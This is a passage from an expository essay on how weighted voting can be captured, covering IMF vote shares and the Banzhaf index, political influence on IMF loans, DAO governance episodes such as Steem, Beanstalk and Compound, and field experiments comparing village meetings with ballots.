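The seventeenth review now includes the harder argument over shares. China has slightly fewer votes than Japan, although its economy is more than four times as large. In April, the IMF (2026) published principles under which shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, without "excessive change" in any one review. The United States, whose consent any agreement will need, wants members to settle on a new formula first.

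### How a vote can be worth nothing

The classic example of the gap between votes and voting power is the 1958 Council of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Community's Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass.

Luxembourg's vote could never change the result. To do so, it would have had to raise the total from 11 to 12, but the other countries all had even numbers of votes, so no combination of them could add up to 11.

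The American lawyer John Banzhaf turned this reasoning into a general measure in 1965. A member is decisive in a winning group if the group would lose without it. A member's Banzhaf index is the number of winning groups in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members.

Luxembourg never matters, so it can be ignored here. (Including it doubles every count and leaves the shares the same.) The other five countries can form seven winning groups:

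- France, Germany and Italy have exactly 12 votes, so each of the three is decisive.
- If Belgium joins them, they have 14. Each large country is still decisive, because without it the group has only ten, but Belgium is not. The same is true if the Netherlands joins instead.
- All five countries have 16 votes. Nobody is decisive, because even without a large country the group has 12.
- Any two large countries with both Belgium and the Netherlands have exactly 12, so all four are decisive. There are three such groups, one for each pair of large countries.

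France is decisive in the first three groups and in two of the last three, which makes five. Belgium is decisive only in the last three. The total for all the countries is 3 × 5 + 2 × 3 = 21.

| Country | Votes | Share of votes | Times decisive | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 5 | 5/21 (23.8%) |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 3 | 3/21 (14.3%) |
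| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 | 0 |

In practice Luxembourg had some power, because the Council had to be unanimous on many subjects. When the Council acted without a proposal from the Commission, the 12 votes also had to come from at least four countries, so Luxembourg could be the fourth alongside the three large ones.

### Measuring power at the Fund

The economist Dennis Leech applied the same method to the Fund in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund* (2002), using the votes of 1999, when the United States had about 17 per cent. He found that it had considerably more power over ordinary decisions than its share suggests. The same is true today. Under a simple majority, the United States would be decisive in roughly three-quarters of the ways the other members could divide, and its Banzhaf index would be about a quarter. The remaining votes are spread across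 so many countries that they often nearly cancel out, leaving the United States to decide the outcome.

The 85 per cent rule lets the United States block any proposal it applies to, but Leech found that it leaves the country with little other power, because so many other members can block as well. If every member voted by tossing a coin, a proposal would get 85 per cent of the votes less than once in 10,000 tries. Leech therefore recommended simple majorities for all decisions. His conclusion makes sense if members want to change things about as often as they want to prevent change, but a country that already has the largest share of the votes has more use for a veto than for the power to pass reforms.

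The usual objection to the index is that it treats every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely, and so ignores alliances and shared interests. Garrett and Tsebelis made this case in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* (1999). Alliances do change the figures. If France and Germany had always voted together in the 1958 Council, their joint index would have been 50 per cent, slightly more than their separate shares combined. Italy's would have risen from 24 to 30 per cent, and Belgium's would have fallen from 14 to 10. At the Fund, the G7 countries have about 41 per cent of the votes and often agree, so in practice they need only a few partners to win an ordinary decision.

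Defenders of the index reply that it is meant to measure the voting rule itself, regardless of which members are currently allied. That makes it useful for designing a constitution, but much less useful for finding out who influences the Fund's loans.

### Loans and seats on the Security Council

Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland looked for political influence in the Fund's loans. Ten of the UN Security Council's 15 members are elected for two years and cannot stand for immediate re-election. While they serve, their votes on wars and sanctions are valuable to the United States and its allies. If the Fund considered only economic need, a seat on the Council should not affect a country's loans.

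*Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) covers nearly 200 countries from 1951 to 2004. It found that countries were more likely to be in an IMF programme while they held a seat on the UN Security Council, even after allowing for economic and political conditions and for lasting differences between countries. Their 2015 paper, *Politics and IMF Conditionality*, examined 314 loan arrangements from 1992 to 2008 and found that Council members had about 30 per cent fewer conditions attached to their loans.

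Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, similarly found that American aid to a country rose by 59 per cent when it joined the Council, and by more in years when the Council was dealing with major events. This makes it more plausible that powerful governments were paying for votes.

There are other possible explanations. Countries don't win seats at random, and a government that campaigns for one may be improving its relations with rich countries anyway. A seat also brings a country's diplomats into daily contact with powerful governments, which might help it bargain even if nobody trades a loan for a vote. The number of conditions is also a crude measure of how strict a loan is, since one demand to halve a budget deficit can be harder to meet than ten about bookkeeping. Sturm had reached a more sceptical conclusion in a 2005 study with Helge Berger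 and Jakob de Haan. When they varied the other factors in their statistical model, some economic predictors of IMF lending held up, but most of the political ones that earlier researchers had proposed did not.

The United States has only 16.5 per cent of the votes, but Randall Stone argues in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that it doesn't need to win a vote to get a loan approved. The Fund's staff negotiate a loan before the board sees it, and the board seldom rejects what they bring. American officials can make their wishes known during the negotiations. Stone argues that they usually leave lending to the normal procedure and step in when an important partner is in trouble. Other members accept this because the Fund would be worth much less to them without the United States.

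The 1995 rescue of Mexico fits his account. The United States wanted a very large loan, and the board approved almost $18 billion, although several European directors abstained in protest.

In *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (2004), a study of 53 countries in the 1990s, Stone also found that when governments broke the terms of their loans, the Fund suspended payments more briefly to those with close ties to the United States or to former colonial powers. Some of these governments may have corrected their policies sooner, which would justify both friendly relations and an early resumption of lending. But the Mexican loan is harder to explain that way. Together with the results on the Security Council, it makes a fairly strong case that politics affects some loans, though not that it decides most of them.

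### Creditors' rights and their limits

The best argument for weighted votes is that the IMF needs its lenders to keep contributing. If each country had one vote, potential borrowers could outvote the lenders and set easy terms for themselves, and the lenders would probably stop contributing. Members accepted this reasoning when they joined, and a small country may well prefer a minor say in a well-funded institution to an equal say in a poorly funded one.

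This argument would be stronger if votes followed contributions more closely. Besides their quotas, some members promise the Fund extra credit through the standing New Arrangements to Borrow. In 2025 Japan's share of that credit was 18.39 per cent, more than the United States' share, although the United States has well over twice as many votes. China's share was 8.70 per cent, also larger than its share of the votes.

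Defenders add that the habit of seeking agreement gives small members a voice that their votes would not. A chair who wants a wide majority has a reason to listen to them, and directors for developing countries can jointly block a decision that needs 85 per cent of the votes. The effect on loans is hard to check. The Bretton Woods Project (2020), a group critical of the Fund, points out that the board generally does not publish its discussions, so outsiders cannot see when a small country's director changed anyone's mind.

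Unequal influence agreed by treaty becomes capture when a member uses its weight for a purpose other than the one for which the others granted it. A creditor uses its votes as intended when it insists on terms likely to get the loan repaid, but not when it gets a borrower's terms softened in return for that country's vote at the UN. Under the treaty, the Fund's money is for members with payments problems, with safeguards to protect the other members. If Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland are right, the Fund's most powerful members have captured some decisions, but not the institution as a whole.

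The veto over quotas is a harder case. Everyone consented to it, and the American government says it supports the increase that Congress has not approved. But a member with a veto over voting shares can protect its own share indefinitely. In the 1970s, when the American share was falling towards 20 per cent, members preserved the veto by raising the majority needed to amend the treaty from 80 to 85 per cent. Most African countries had joined by then, on terms written before they were independent. Buchanan and Tullock assume that members choose a rule without knowing whom it will benefit, but by the 1970s every member knew who would hold the veto.

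## Votes in proportion to tokens: blockchain organisations

Anyone with enough money can buy votes in a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whereas a country cannot sell its votes at the International Monetary Fund. A DAO is a group that manages money or software through programs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep so that no single owner can alter it. It issues tokens that people can trade like shares, and each token normally carries one vote. Some DAOs run clubs or fund public projects, but the best-known ones govern lending services and exchanges that hold billions of dollars of other people's money. *Future of Algorithmic Organization* (Sharma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of DAOs at more than 13,000, with $24.5 billion in their treasuries.

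### From a forum post to running code

Token holders can vote themselves or delegate their votes. The delegate cannot sell the tokens, and the holder can take the votes back at any time. A proposal usually begins as a post on an online forum, where other members comment on it. *A Review of DAO Governance* (Han, Lee and Li, 2025) notes that the proposer often has no duty to change anything in response. The vote that follows typically lasts a few days, and the proposal passes if it meets the quorum and more tokens vote for it than against. In some DAOs the software then carries out the decision automatically, for example by moving money or changing an interest rate. Many others vote on a website called Snapshot, where voting is free, and rely on trusted members to carry out the result.

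Suppose a DAO has 10 million tokens and a quorum of 400,000, and holders cast 1.2 million votes on a proposal. The side with 600,001 votes wins, although it holds only 6 per cent of the tokens. If turnout just meets the quorum, 2 per cent is enough. One buyer can pack the vote by acquiring more tokens, without having to recruit members as Microsoft's employee did in Sweden.

Close votes are rare, however. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) cites an earlier finding that proposals at Compound, a large lending service, won 88.6 per cent of the votes on average. The researchers also examined 127,281 Snapshot proposals from 2020 to 2023. An option that the proposal's author voted for received a vote share 58.8 percentage points higher than a similar option that the author did not choose. Where the researchers could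 separate out the author's own tokens, these explained about a third of the advantage. The rest came from other voters, who can normally see the author's choice while voting is still open.

Those voters may be deferring to someone who knows more, or the proposer may have waited until the forum agreed before calling a vote. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, so a lopsided result may reflect real agreement or merely a habit of following the proposer. The advantage was smaller in the largest financial DAOs, at 27 to 33 points.

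### Who holds the votes

*Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent survey of voting power. It covers 54 DAOs, the number left from all 7,864 organisations listed on the voting site Tally after removing tests, duplicates, inactive projects and those whose tokens could not be matched to market data. In the 52 with data on delegates, the largest delegate held a median of 41.6 per cent of the delegated votes in October 2026, and the ten largest together held 97.8 per cent. A delegate with 41.6 per cent has an outright majority whenever less than about 71 per cent of the other delegated votes are cast, so its voting power exceeds its share of the votes, as the Banzhaf index would also show.

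Quorums gave little protection. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where Madhwal and colleagues could make the comparison, the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone, though it could still lose if enough others voted against it. In another 11 DAOs, the quorum was larger than all the delegated votes combined, so nobody could pass anything until more holders delegated. Lowering quorums would ease that deadlock but make the first 24 DAOs easier to control.

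These figures count blockchain addresses, and one person can own several, so the real concentration may be higher. However, a large delegate may represent hundreds of holders who chose it and can leave. Madhwal and colleagues say that their figures do not show that anyone has coordinated or captured a vote.

*Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank working paper by Born, Gati and colleagues, examined ownership as well as delegation in four financial DAOs (Aave, Ampleforth, MakerDAO and Uniswap) in 2022 and 2023. The number of addresses holding a DAO's tokens ranged from about 26,000 to 370,000, but in every DAO the 100 largest held more than 80 per cent of the tokens. These large holders included Uniswap itself, whose addresses held 43 per cent of its tokens, a figure that may include the founders' share as well as the treasury. They also included exchanges, which held 16 per cent of Aave's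 tokens and 19 per cent of Ampleforth's, partly for their customers. The top voters were mostly delegates, and Born and colleagues could not identify more than a third of them.

Some of the concentration comes from rules that DAOs adopted for good reasons. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined the programs of 48 DAOs with large treasuries and found three such rules:

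- **Registration.** In 36 of the DAOs, holders must register their tokens before they can vote, partly so that the DAO can stop its own treasury from voting. On average, holders had registered only 21 per cent of the eligible tokens. Many of the rest sat on exchanges or in lending programs that could not or did not register them.
- **Staking.** In 15 DAOs, holders must also lock up their tokens, so that nobody can buy votes, use them and sell at once. The exchange Curve gives the most votes to holders who lock for four years. Many prefer to hand their tokens to a service called Convex, which locks them and gives the holder a tradable substitute. Convex keeps the votes, and it now has 53 per cent of those at Curve.
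- **Delegation.** A holder can usually name only one delegate. In the DAO Gitcoin, the ten largest voters had 19.5 percentage points more of the vote when Pahari and colleagues counted delegated votes than when they counted direct ones. In about 40 per cent of DAOs with delegation, it made almost no difference.

Holders also choose delegates with little information. In *Fairness in Token Delegation*, Messias and Ide (2025) used language models to infer holders' priorities from posts on 14 DAO forums. They found that the records of the holders' delegates often did not match those priorities. Tally lets users rank delegates by how many votes each already has, which makes the largest ones easiest to find.

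Whoever controls a DAO's votes may not control its business. Han and colleagues note that the company Uniswap Labs developed Uniswap's main software updates without a DAO vote. The Defiant's *ECB Study Concludes DeFi DAOs Aren't as Decentralized as They Claim* reports that several disputes were under way when the working paper came out in 2026, and that many projects were questioning whether the division between a company and a DAO still made sense. Spreading tokens more evenly would not settle whether to keep that division.

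### Steem: exchanges vote with their customers' deposits

Token holders on the Steem blockchain, which stores blog posts and pays their writers, elect "witnesses" to run it. Witnesses keep the record and decide which version of the software to use. *Comparison of Decentralization in DPoS and PoW Blockchains* (2020) describes a group of 21 witnesses who do the daily work, with permanent places for the top 20 by votes. Each account can vote for up to 30 candidates, and all its tokens count for each of them. The largest bloc can therefore fill all 20 places, even if it is well short of a majority.

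In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of a rival blockchain called Tron, bought Steemit, the company that had built Steem. Steemit owned about 65 million tokens. Modern Consensus' *Huobi, Binance Steemed at Justin Sun Hive Takeover* gives this as 20 per cent of the votes, and *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, gives 30 per cent. The witnesses worried that Sun would use the tokens to take over, and on 24 February they changed the software so that the tokens could not be used to vote.

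On 2 March three exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, put more than 42 million tokens into voting accounts, according to The Block's *Tron takeover?*. Most of these tokens were customers' deposits. With the exchanges' help, Sun's side voted out all 20 witnesses and restored its own votes. By Modern Consensus' figures, the exchanges' and Sun's holdings together came to only about 30 per cent of the votes.

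On 17 March, Sun's opponents announced that they were leaving for Hive, a copy of Steem that would give holders new tokens for their existing ones, except for Sun's 65 million. Binance and Huobi, which Modern Consensus says Sun had tricked into backing his takeover, supported Hive. Sun kept control of Steem but could not stop others from copying it. Copying suits a network whose main assets are its software, posts and users, but members of a lending service cannot copy the dollars and other assets deposited there.

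Sun also had a grievance, because he had bought his tokens legally and the witnesses had disabled them without asking the token holders. But the usual argument for giving larger owners more votes is that they lose more from bad decisions. That argument does not cover exchanges that voted with their depositors' tokens, because the depositors bore the risk. The result was capture, even though each side could say it was defending the network.

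### Beanstalk: a majority for a single transaction

In April 2022 someone took control of Beanstalk, a DAO that issued a digital currency meant to be worth one dollar, without a significant stake in it. The attacker used a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same blockchain transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay, the whole transaction is cancelled, so the lender can safely lend very large sums to a stranger.

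*Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) describes how the attacker first submitted a proposal that pointed to a program not yet on the blockchain, so members could not read what it would do. Beanstalk's emergency procedure required a 24-hour wait, after which a two-thirds majority could pass a proposal and carry it out immediately. After the wait, in a single transaction on 17 April, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion, used it to obtain roughly 80 per cent of the votes, passed the proposal, moved Beanstalk's assets to a private account and repaid the loan.

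Beanstalk's users lost about $182 million. *SoK* puts the attacker's profit at about $76 million. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) puts it at more than $180 million, but that figure seems to be the users' loss. The paper also reports that the attacker disguised the theft with a proposal to donate to Ukraine.

Beanstalk's delay came before the vote, so members had a day to inspect a proposal they could not read but no time to react once the attacker had the votes. The danger was already well known. Two years earlier, *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020) had described how MakerDAO could be attacked in a similar way. Within two weeks of the researchers' first warning, MakerDAO switched on a 24-hour delay between a vote and its effects.

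A DAO can easily stop flash-loan attacks by counting only the tokens that people held at some moment before the voting, because a loan that lasts for one transaction then gives the borrower no votes. Han and colleagues report that DAOs typically count holdings at the time of the proposal. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* suggests going further by averaging each voter's holdings over time, which would also reduce the voting power of anyone who buys shortly before the count. However, it would give genuine new members less say too, the same drawback as the waiting period that Updegrove considered for ISO. After the attack on Beanstalk, the project chose a human safeguard, a multisig, which is an account that several people must sign for.

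### Compound: a narrow win, then a settlement

The 2024 dispute at Compound involved owners who had bought their tokens months before. An anonymous investor known as Humpy led a group called the Golden Boys. The group wanted Compound to put 499,000 of its COMP tokens, worth about $24 million, into an investment product the group had designed. That was 5 per cent of all COMP and, according to Bankless' *Compound Negotiates End to Governance Crisis*, a quarter of Compound's treasury. Blockworks reports that Humpy had acquired $4.5 million of COMP from an exchange 88 days before.

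Two earlier versions failed. The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024) reports that the third, Proposal 289, passed on Sunday 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636. Only 57 addresses voted, according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*. The winning side held 6.8 per cent of all COMP, close to the 6 per cent in the example above. If tokens worth about $1.2 million had switched sides, the proposal would have failed.

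Michael Lewellen, a security adviser to Compound, had said the group's persistence could amount to a "governance attack". Humpy replied that it was wrong to call this stealing, because the money would go into a trust with limits on its use. But the trading firm Wintermute pointed out that only the Golden Boys' own multisig could withdraw it, so even if Compound voted to take its money back, it would have to wait for the group to return it. One person named as a signatory said he had not known about the vote, though he thought the group was self-serving rather than malicious. Compound's head of growth said better investments were available anyway.

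Like MakerDAO, Compound has a delay after each vote, called a timelock, and the two sides used it to bargain. Compound's team offered to create a product that would pay 30 per cent of the service's reserves each year to holders who staked their COMP, in proportion to their stakes. CoinDesk's *COMP Token Rises as Whale Backs Down on Supposed 'Governance Attack'* (2024) reports that the DAO would control the product. The Defiant reports that if Humpy refused, the team would use its own multisig to install a new voting program that took away the group's votes. Humpy cancelled Proposal 289.

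The settlement saved the $24 million, but both sides bargained from power rather than persuasion. Humpy had the votes, and the team had keys that could override them. The closing stage of Steinberg's trade rounds is similar, in that the formal rule matters less than what each side can do outside it. Small holders would also have gained from the promised payments, but large holders would have received the most. It is unclear whether Compound ever launched the product.

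In April 2025, members approved a more formal version of the emergency multisig for one year. In October, *Renewing the Community Multisig* (cylon and PGov, 2025) proposed extending it, but the proposal was cancelled before it took effect. Compound therefore still had to decide how much power to give the multisig's signers to protect it from its own voters.

### When a large stake becomes dangerous

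Large holders, known as whales, have some reason to behave well, since they lose the most if the DAO fails. They also have the resources to study proposals that a small holder would ignore. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, by Han, Lee and Li (*Management Science*, 2026), presents a model of when this restraint breaks down.

The model has one whale and many small users. The whale can propose something that benefits only itself and reduces the platform's value, but it needs half the tokens to win. It must buy whatever tokens it lacks, and each purchase raises the price of the next. If it wins, it also loses money on the tokens it holds.

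Suppose the tokens are worth $100 million in total, and the proposal would give the whale $12 million while destroying a fifth of the platform's value. The whale pays an average of 25 per cent above the normal price if it needs to buy 40 per cent of the tokens, but only 5 per cent above if it needs 10 per cent.

| Whale's stake at the start | Tokens to buy | Extra cost of buying | Loss on tokens held | Total cost | Worth doing for $12 million? |
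|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million | No |
| 40% | 10% | $0.5 million | $10 million | $10.5 million | Yes |
| 70% | None | None | $14 million | $14 million | No |

The most dangerous whale therefore has a middling stake, large enough to win cheaply but too small to bear most of the damage. When turnout is low, a much smaller stake becomes dangerous. Humpy's side needed far less than half of all COMP.

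Han, Lee and Li tested the model on 570 DAOs between July 2020 and September 2024. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all voters' shares. The index is 0.10 for ten equal voters and 1 when one voter holds everything. When a DAO's index rose by one standard deviation, the money deposited on its platform grew 3.9 percentage points more slowly the following week. Growth was slowest where a whale held an intermediate share, as the model predicts.

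The comparison is within each DAO over time, so lasting differences between DAOs cannot explain the result. Cause and effect could still run the other way, because small users may be the first to leave a troubled platform, which concentrates the remaining votes. Han, Lee and Li try to address this by using changes in concentration predicted from free token distributions, and the result holds. But these distributions may also attract deposits directly, so some doubt remains.

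Madhwal and colleagues, however, found almost no relation between concentration and the total value of the tokens among 28 DAOs, though the number of holders and delegates was clearly related to that value. Their sample was too small to detect anything but a strong relation, and they compared DAOs of different sizes at one moment instead of following their growth. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that concentrated voting may slow a platform's growth even though large platforms can also have concentrated voting.

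Neither study observes capture. Balietti and colleagues cite earlier work showing that holders who could change a vote's outcome rarely do. In Born and colleagues' data, Uniswap's top voter was the investment firm a16z, and 125 other holders had delegated their votes to it by May 2023. If those holders like how a16z votes, its influence is closer to leadership than to capture. A better test of capture is whether large holders pass measures that pay them at other holders' expense, as happened at Beanstalk and nearly happened at Compound.

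### Delays, locks and second chambers

Of the proposed remedies, a delay between the vote and its effects has the best record. It gave Compound time to negotiate, and it would have let Beanstalk's users see the theft coming. But a delay also slows urgent repairs, and Madhwal and colleagues stress that it protects nobody unless someone can cancel the decision before it takes effect. That usually means a small committee with emergency powers, which could itself be captured. DAOs are still working out when these committees may act. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) cites a consultation that GnosisDAO held on this question around the beginning of that year.

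Requiring voters to lock their tokens makes an attacker keep them while their price falls. According to Pahari and colleagues, nobody has used newly bought tokens to attack any of the DAOs in their sample that require locking. That depends on what counts as an attack, because one of those DAOs is Balancer. In 2022 a voter known as Humpy used several accounts to gather more than half the votes there and pass proposals that paid him, until he and Balancer agreed to what The Block calls a peace treaty. Locking did not stop him, perhaps because he could earn enough from his votes to make the wait worthwhile.

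Han, Lee and Li found that deposits grew 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points faster per week in DAOs with staking. This difference seems too large to come from better decisions alone, since an extra 5.6 per cent a week would make a platform about 17 times larger after a year. DAOs that introduce locking often pay holders to lock their tokens, and these payments probably attract deposits whether or not locking improves the voting. Locking also gave Convex much of the voting power in Curve, so it can replace a temporary large holder with a permanent one.

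Quadratic voting is designed to reduce the concentration of voting power by making each extra vote require more tokens than the last. In a simple version, a holder's votes equal the square root of their number of tokens. Someone with 100 tokens gets 10 votes and someone with 10,000 gets 100, so a hundred times as many tokens brings only ten times as many votes. But the large holder can get 1,000 votes by dividing the 10,000 tokens among 100 accounts, or 10,000 votes by putting one token in each of 10,000 accounts. Small holders who use one account still have their votes reduced, so voting power becomes more concentrated than it would be with one vote per token.

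It can work only if the DAO knows who its voters are. Only two of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied verify identities. One, Goldfinch, lets anyone own tokens but checks holders' identities before they vote. Holders have registered less than 0.5 per cent of its tokens.

Letting holders split their votes among several delegates is a smaller change that could make delegation fairer. 0x, which allows this, was the only DAO where Pahari and colleagues found delegated votes less concentrated than direct ones. They suggest that exchanges could use the same method to pass votes on to their customers. At Steem, this would have let the people who owned the deposits decide.

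Another possibility is a second chamber whose seats cannot be won by buying tokens. In 2022 the Optimism network set up a Citizens' House, with one vote per member, alongside a house of token holders. Since 2025 Lido, which holds users' deposits of the currency ether, has let depositors delay or block its token holders' decisions. Someone buying tokens to gain control would then also have to win over people whose interests differ from the token holders', much as Montreal's rule requires a majority of both rich and poor countries. Councils elected by token vote offer weaker protection, because a large enough bloc can choose every member, as Sun's did at Steem. There is little evidence yet on how well a true second chamber would withstand a determined whale. If it gave each account one vote, it would also be vulnerable to people voting under false identities.

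## Village meetings and citizens' assemblies

One person can't pose as many at a village meeting, as they can in a token vote, because villagers know each other by sight. But although anyone may come, few do, and those few tend to be the village head, his officials and other people who already have influence. Citizens' assemblies try to avoid this by choosing members by lot, so that a faction can't pack them by turning up. The evidence on village meetings is stronger than the evidence on citizens' assemblies, because several governments have let researchers randomly assign villages to hold a meeting or use another method.

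### A meeting or a ballot in Indonesia

*Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken 2010) describes an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages that were applying to a national programme for money to build small works such as roads, wells and irrigation channels. Each village had to propose two projects, a general one and one chosen only by women. The hamlets within the village first nominated ideas for both. Olken then randomly assigned 32 villages to choose from these nominations at meetings and the other 17 to choose by ballot. In the ballot villages, all adults could vote on the general project and all women on the women's project, and the idea with the most votes won.

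About 48 people came to a typical meeting, in villages with an average population of 2,200. Most were officials, neighbourhood heads or people speaking for village groups. An outside facilitator helped the hamlets' representatives discuss the ideas until they settled on one. In the villages with ballots, an average of 807 people voted, 79 per cent of those eligible. A meeting took about three hours and voting about ten minutes, so poorer villagers could more easily take part in a ballot.

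The ballot made almost no difference to the type of general project chosen. Roads and bridges won in 59 per cent of the villages that voted and 61 per cent of those that held meetings. Ballots moved the women's projects to poorer hamlets but also brought the types of project closer to what village leaders wanted, though the evidence for the second change is weaker.

Olken suggests an explanation for this combination. Almost everyone he interviewed would rather have a second-best project in their own hamlet than their favourite project in a place too far away to use. Poor women may therefore have voted for whatever their hamlet had nominated, and leaders may have had more say over nominations in poor hamlets. The poorest hamlets were 19 percentage points more likely than the richest to nominate a road as the women's project, but the difference could be due to chance because there were so few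 villages.

One village head had planned to use his influence at the meeting to get a project for Hamlet Five, whose support he needed at the next election. When his village had to hold a ballot instead, he persuaded people in Hamlet Four to vote for Hamlet Five's project by promising to lobby later for a road for Hamlet Four. Olken thinks such deals may explain why the general project changed so little. The men who dominated village politics dealt with each other every year, so they could trade favours, whereas women seldom had a later decision to offer in return. Kearns's colour games did not allow this kind of bargain.

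Although the projects were much the same, villagers liked them far more after a ballot. The share who said the project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher, and the share who said they would contribute labour, money or food to building it was 17 points higher. These differences remained when Olken controlled for the type of project and whether it was in the respondent's hamlet. Women were happier with the women's project after a ballot, but men, who had no vote on it, were not, which suggests that taking part made people more satisfied.

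These were answers to a survey of about five households per village, and Olken did not observe whether people later turned up to dig. People may also be more pleased with their first ballot than with their tenth. Still, the result is a problem for the argument that meetings work because people accept decisions they have discussed, since most people were not at the meeting and had not discussed these decisions.

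### Who speaks in an Afghan village

A larger experiment found that a ballot did reduce village leaders' influence. In *Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation*, Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2013) studied 250 Afghan villages that received an average of about $31,000 each for local projects. In each village, an elected council consulted the villagers and drew up a list of possible projects. In half the villages, chosen at random, adults then voted on the list by secret ballot. In the other half, the council held an open meeting without a formal vote and then chose the projects itself.

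The meeting resembled the traditional jirga or shura, a council of elders that decides by consensus. But the elected council judged whether there was consensus while having a stake in the outcome, and it could ignore what it heard. The experiment therefore compares a ballot with consultation, and provides less evidence about meetings where any villager could block the result.

On average, 143 villagers and 12 council members attended each meeting, a far better turnout than in Indonesia. Observers reported that about half the council members spoke, compared with one in eight village men and one in 20 village women. Council members had more influence than anyone else in 98 per cent of the meetings, and in 35 per cent they alone made the choice.

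Before anyone knew which method a village would use, Beath and colleagues had asked ten randomly chosen male heads of household there, along with groups of its leading men and leading women, what they wanted. A project was more likely to win if the leading men preferred it where a meeting advised the council, but their preferences had no detectable effect where the village held a ballot. Ordinary men's preferences counted under both methods. The survey did not include ordinary women, so the experiment cannot show which method served them better.

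Leaders might have backed different projects because they knew more about what the village needed. To test this, Beath and colleagues measured how far the finished projects were from the headman's house. Projects villagers chose by ballot were farther away than those councils chose after meetings. This difference did not appear for projects outside the programme, or for headmen who took office after the choice. The statistical evidence is only moderately strong, but this looks like capture, because it is hard to think of a public-spirited reason why consultation should put wells nearer to the headman.

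| | Indonesia | Afghanistan |
|---|---|---|
| Villages | 49 | 250 |
| Average attendance at a meeting | 48 | 143 villagers and 12 council members |
| Average number of voters in a ballot | 807 | 251 |
| Effect of a ballot on the type of project | None on general projects | Leading men lost their influence |
| Effect of a ballot on location | Women's projects moved to poorer hamlets | Projects were farther from the headman's house |
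| Effect of a ballot on satisfaction | Higher | Higher |

Much of the leaders' influence in Afghanistan came through the councils' lists of proposed projects. Councils knew in advance whether their village would choose by meeting or by ballot, and they were more likely to list the leading men's favourites when it would choose by meeting. Once a project was on the list, the men's support for it made only a small further difference. Villagers who voted by ballot could still choose only from the council's list. In both groups of villages, 40 per cent of the men interviewed said the process had left out important projects.

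Whether ballots produced better projects is less clear. In the published version of the study, Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2017) report that villagers thought better of the local economy and government after a ballot, but find no systematic evidence that the projects did more good on average. The leaders may have controlled where the benefits went without reducing the total benefit.

When a ballot replaces a meeting, more people take part, they discuss less, and their neighbours cannot see how they vote. In a student thesis, Borne (2023) tried to isolate the effect of secrecy by comparing secret ballots with a show of hands in Cabo Delgado, Mozambique. Secret voting brought decisions closer to what the general population wanted. If larger studies confirm this, a village could keep its meeting and remove much of the pressure on voters by ending it with a secret vote.

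### What the discussion leader changes

A discussion leader can change a meeting's result even without a stake in it. In 2004 the island state of São Tomé and Príncipe held meetings across the country about how to spend the oil revenue it expected. The organisers assigned discussion leaders to the meetings at random. *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006) found that meetings led by the same person reached more similar conclusions than others did, and that on many questions the leader's identity accounted for more than a third of the variation between meetings.

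Even without bad intent, a leader can influence a group by rephrasing a question, calling on one person before another, or summing up a muddled discussion. The leaders in São Tomé had different opinions, so their effects would partly have cancelled out across the country, and no faction gained control. But someone who could appoint all the leaders, or train them to favour the same answer, could move the national result a long way without attending any meetings.

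In Tanzania, by contrast, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues found no evidence that facilitators or other group members had swayed people's opinions. They invited a nationally representative sample of voters to discuss, in small groups and with well-known experts, what the country should do with newly discovered natural gas. Participants became more supportive of independent oversight of the revenue and of selling the gas abroad instead of subsidising fuel at home. Hearing the same information without the discussion did not have this effect.

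The two results probably differ because the researchers measured different things. In São Tomé they measured the group's conclusion, which passed through the leader. In Tanzania each participant answered a questionnaire alone. A facilitator has much more power when a group has to reach one shared answer, as it does when it makes a decision.

### Women in the meeting and women in office

If meetings favour people who already have influence, an obvious remedy is to require the others to take part. Sierra Leone tried this after its civil war of 1991 to 2002, which many scholars blamed partly on the chiefs' exclusion of young people. A programme called GoBifo ("move forward") gave villages $4,667 each, about $100 per household. It set up village development committees, required one of the three signatories on the village bank account to be a woman, and recorded how many women and young adults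 spoke at meetings. Each village had about six months of a facilitator's time over three and a half years. The programme spent about as much on training, facilitation and supervision as on the grants.

*Reshaping Institutions* (Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, 2012) followed 236 villages, some of which were randomly assigned to receive the programme. It worked as a building programme. The share of villages with a working latrine was 46 per cent without the programme and 21 percentage points higher with it, and households in the programme villages owned more. But across 155 measures of how villages made decisions, worked together and treated excluded groups, the average effect was 0.03 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. After the programme, women were no more likely to attend a meeting or to speak at one. The chiefs had as much control over the new committees as over similar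 bodies elsewhere.

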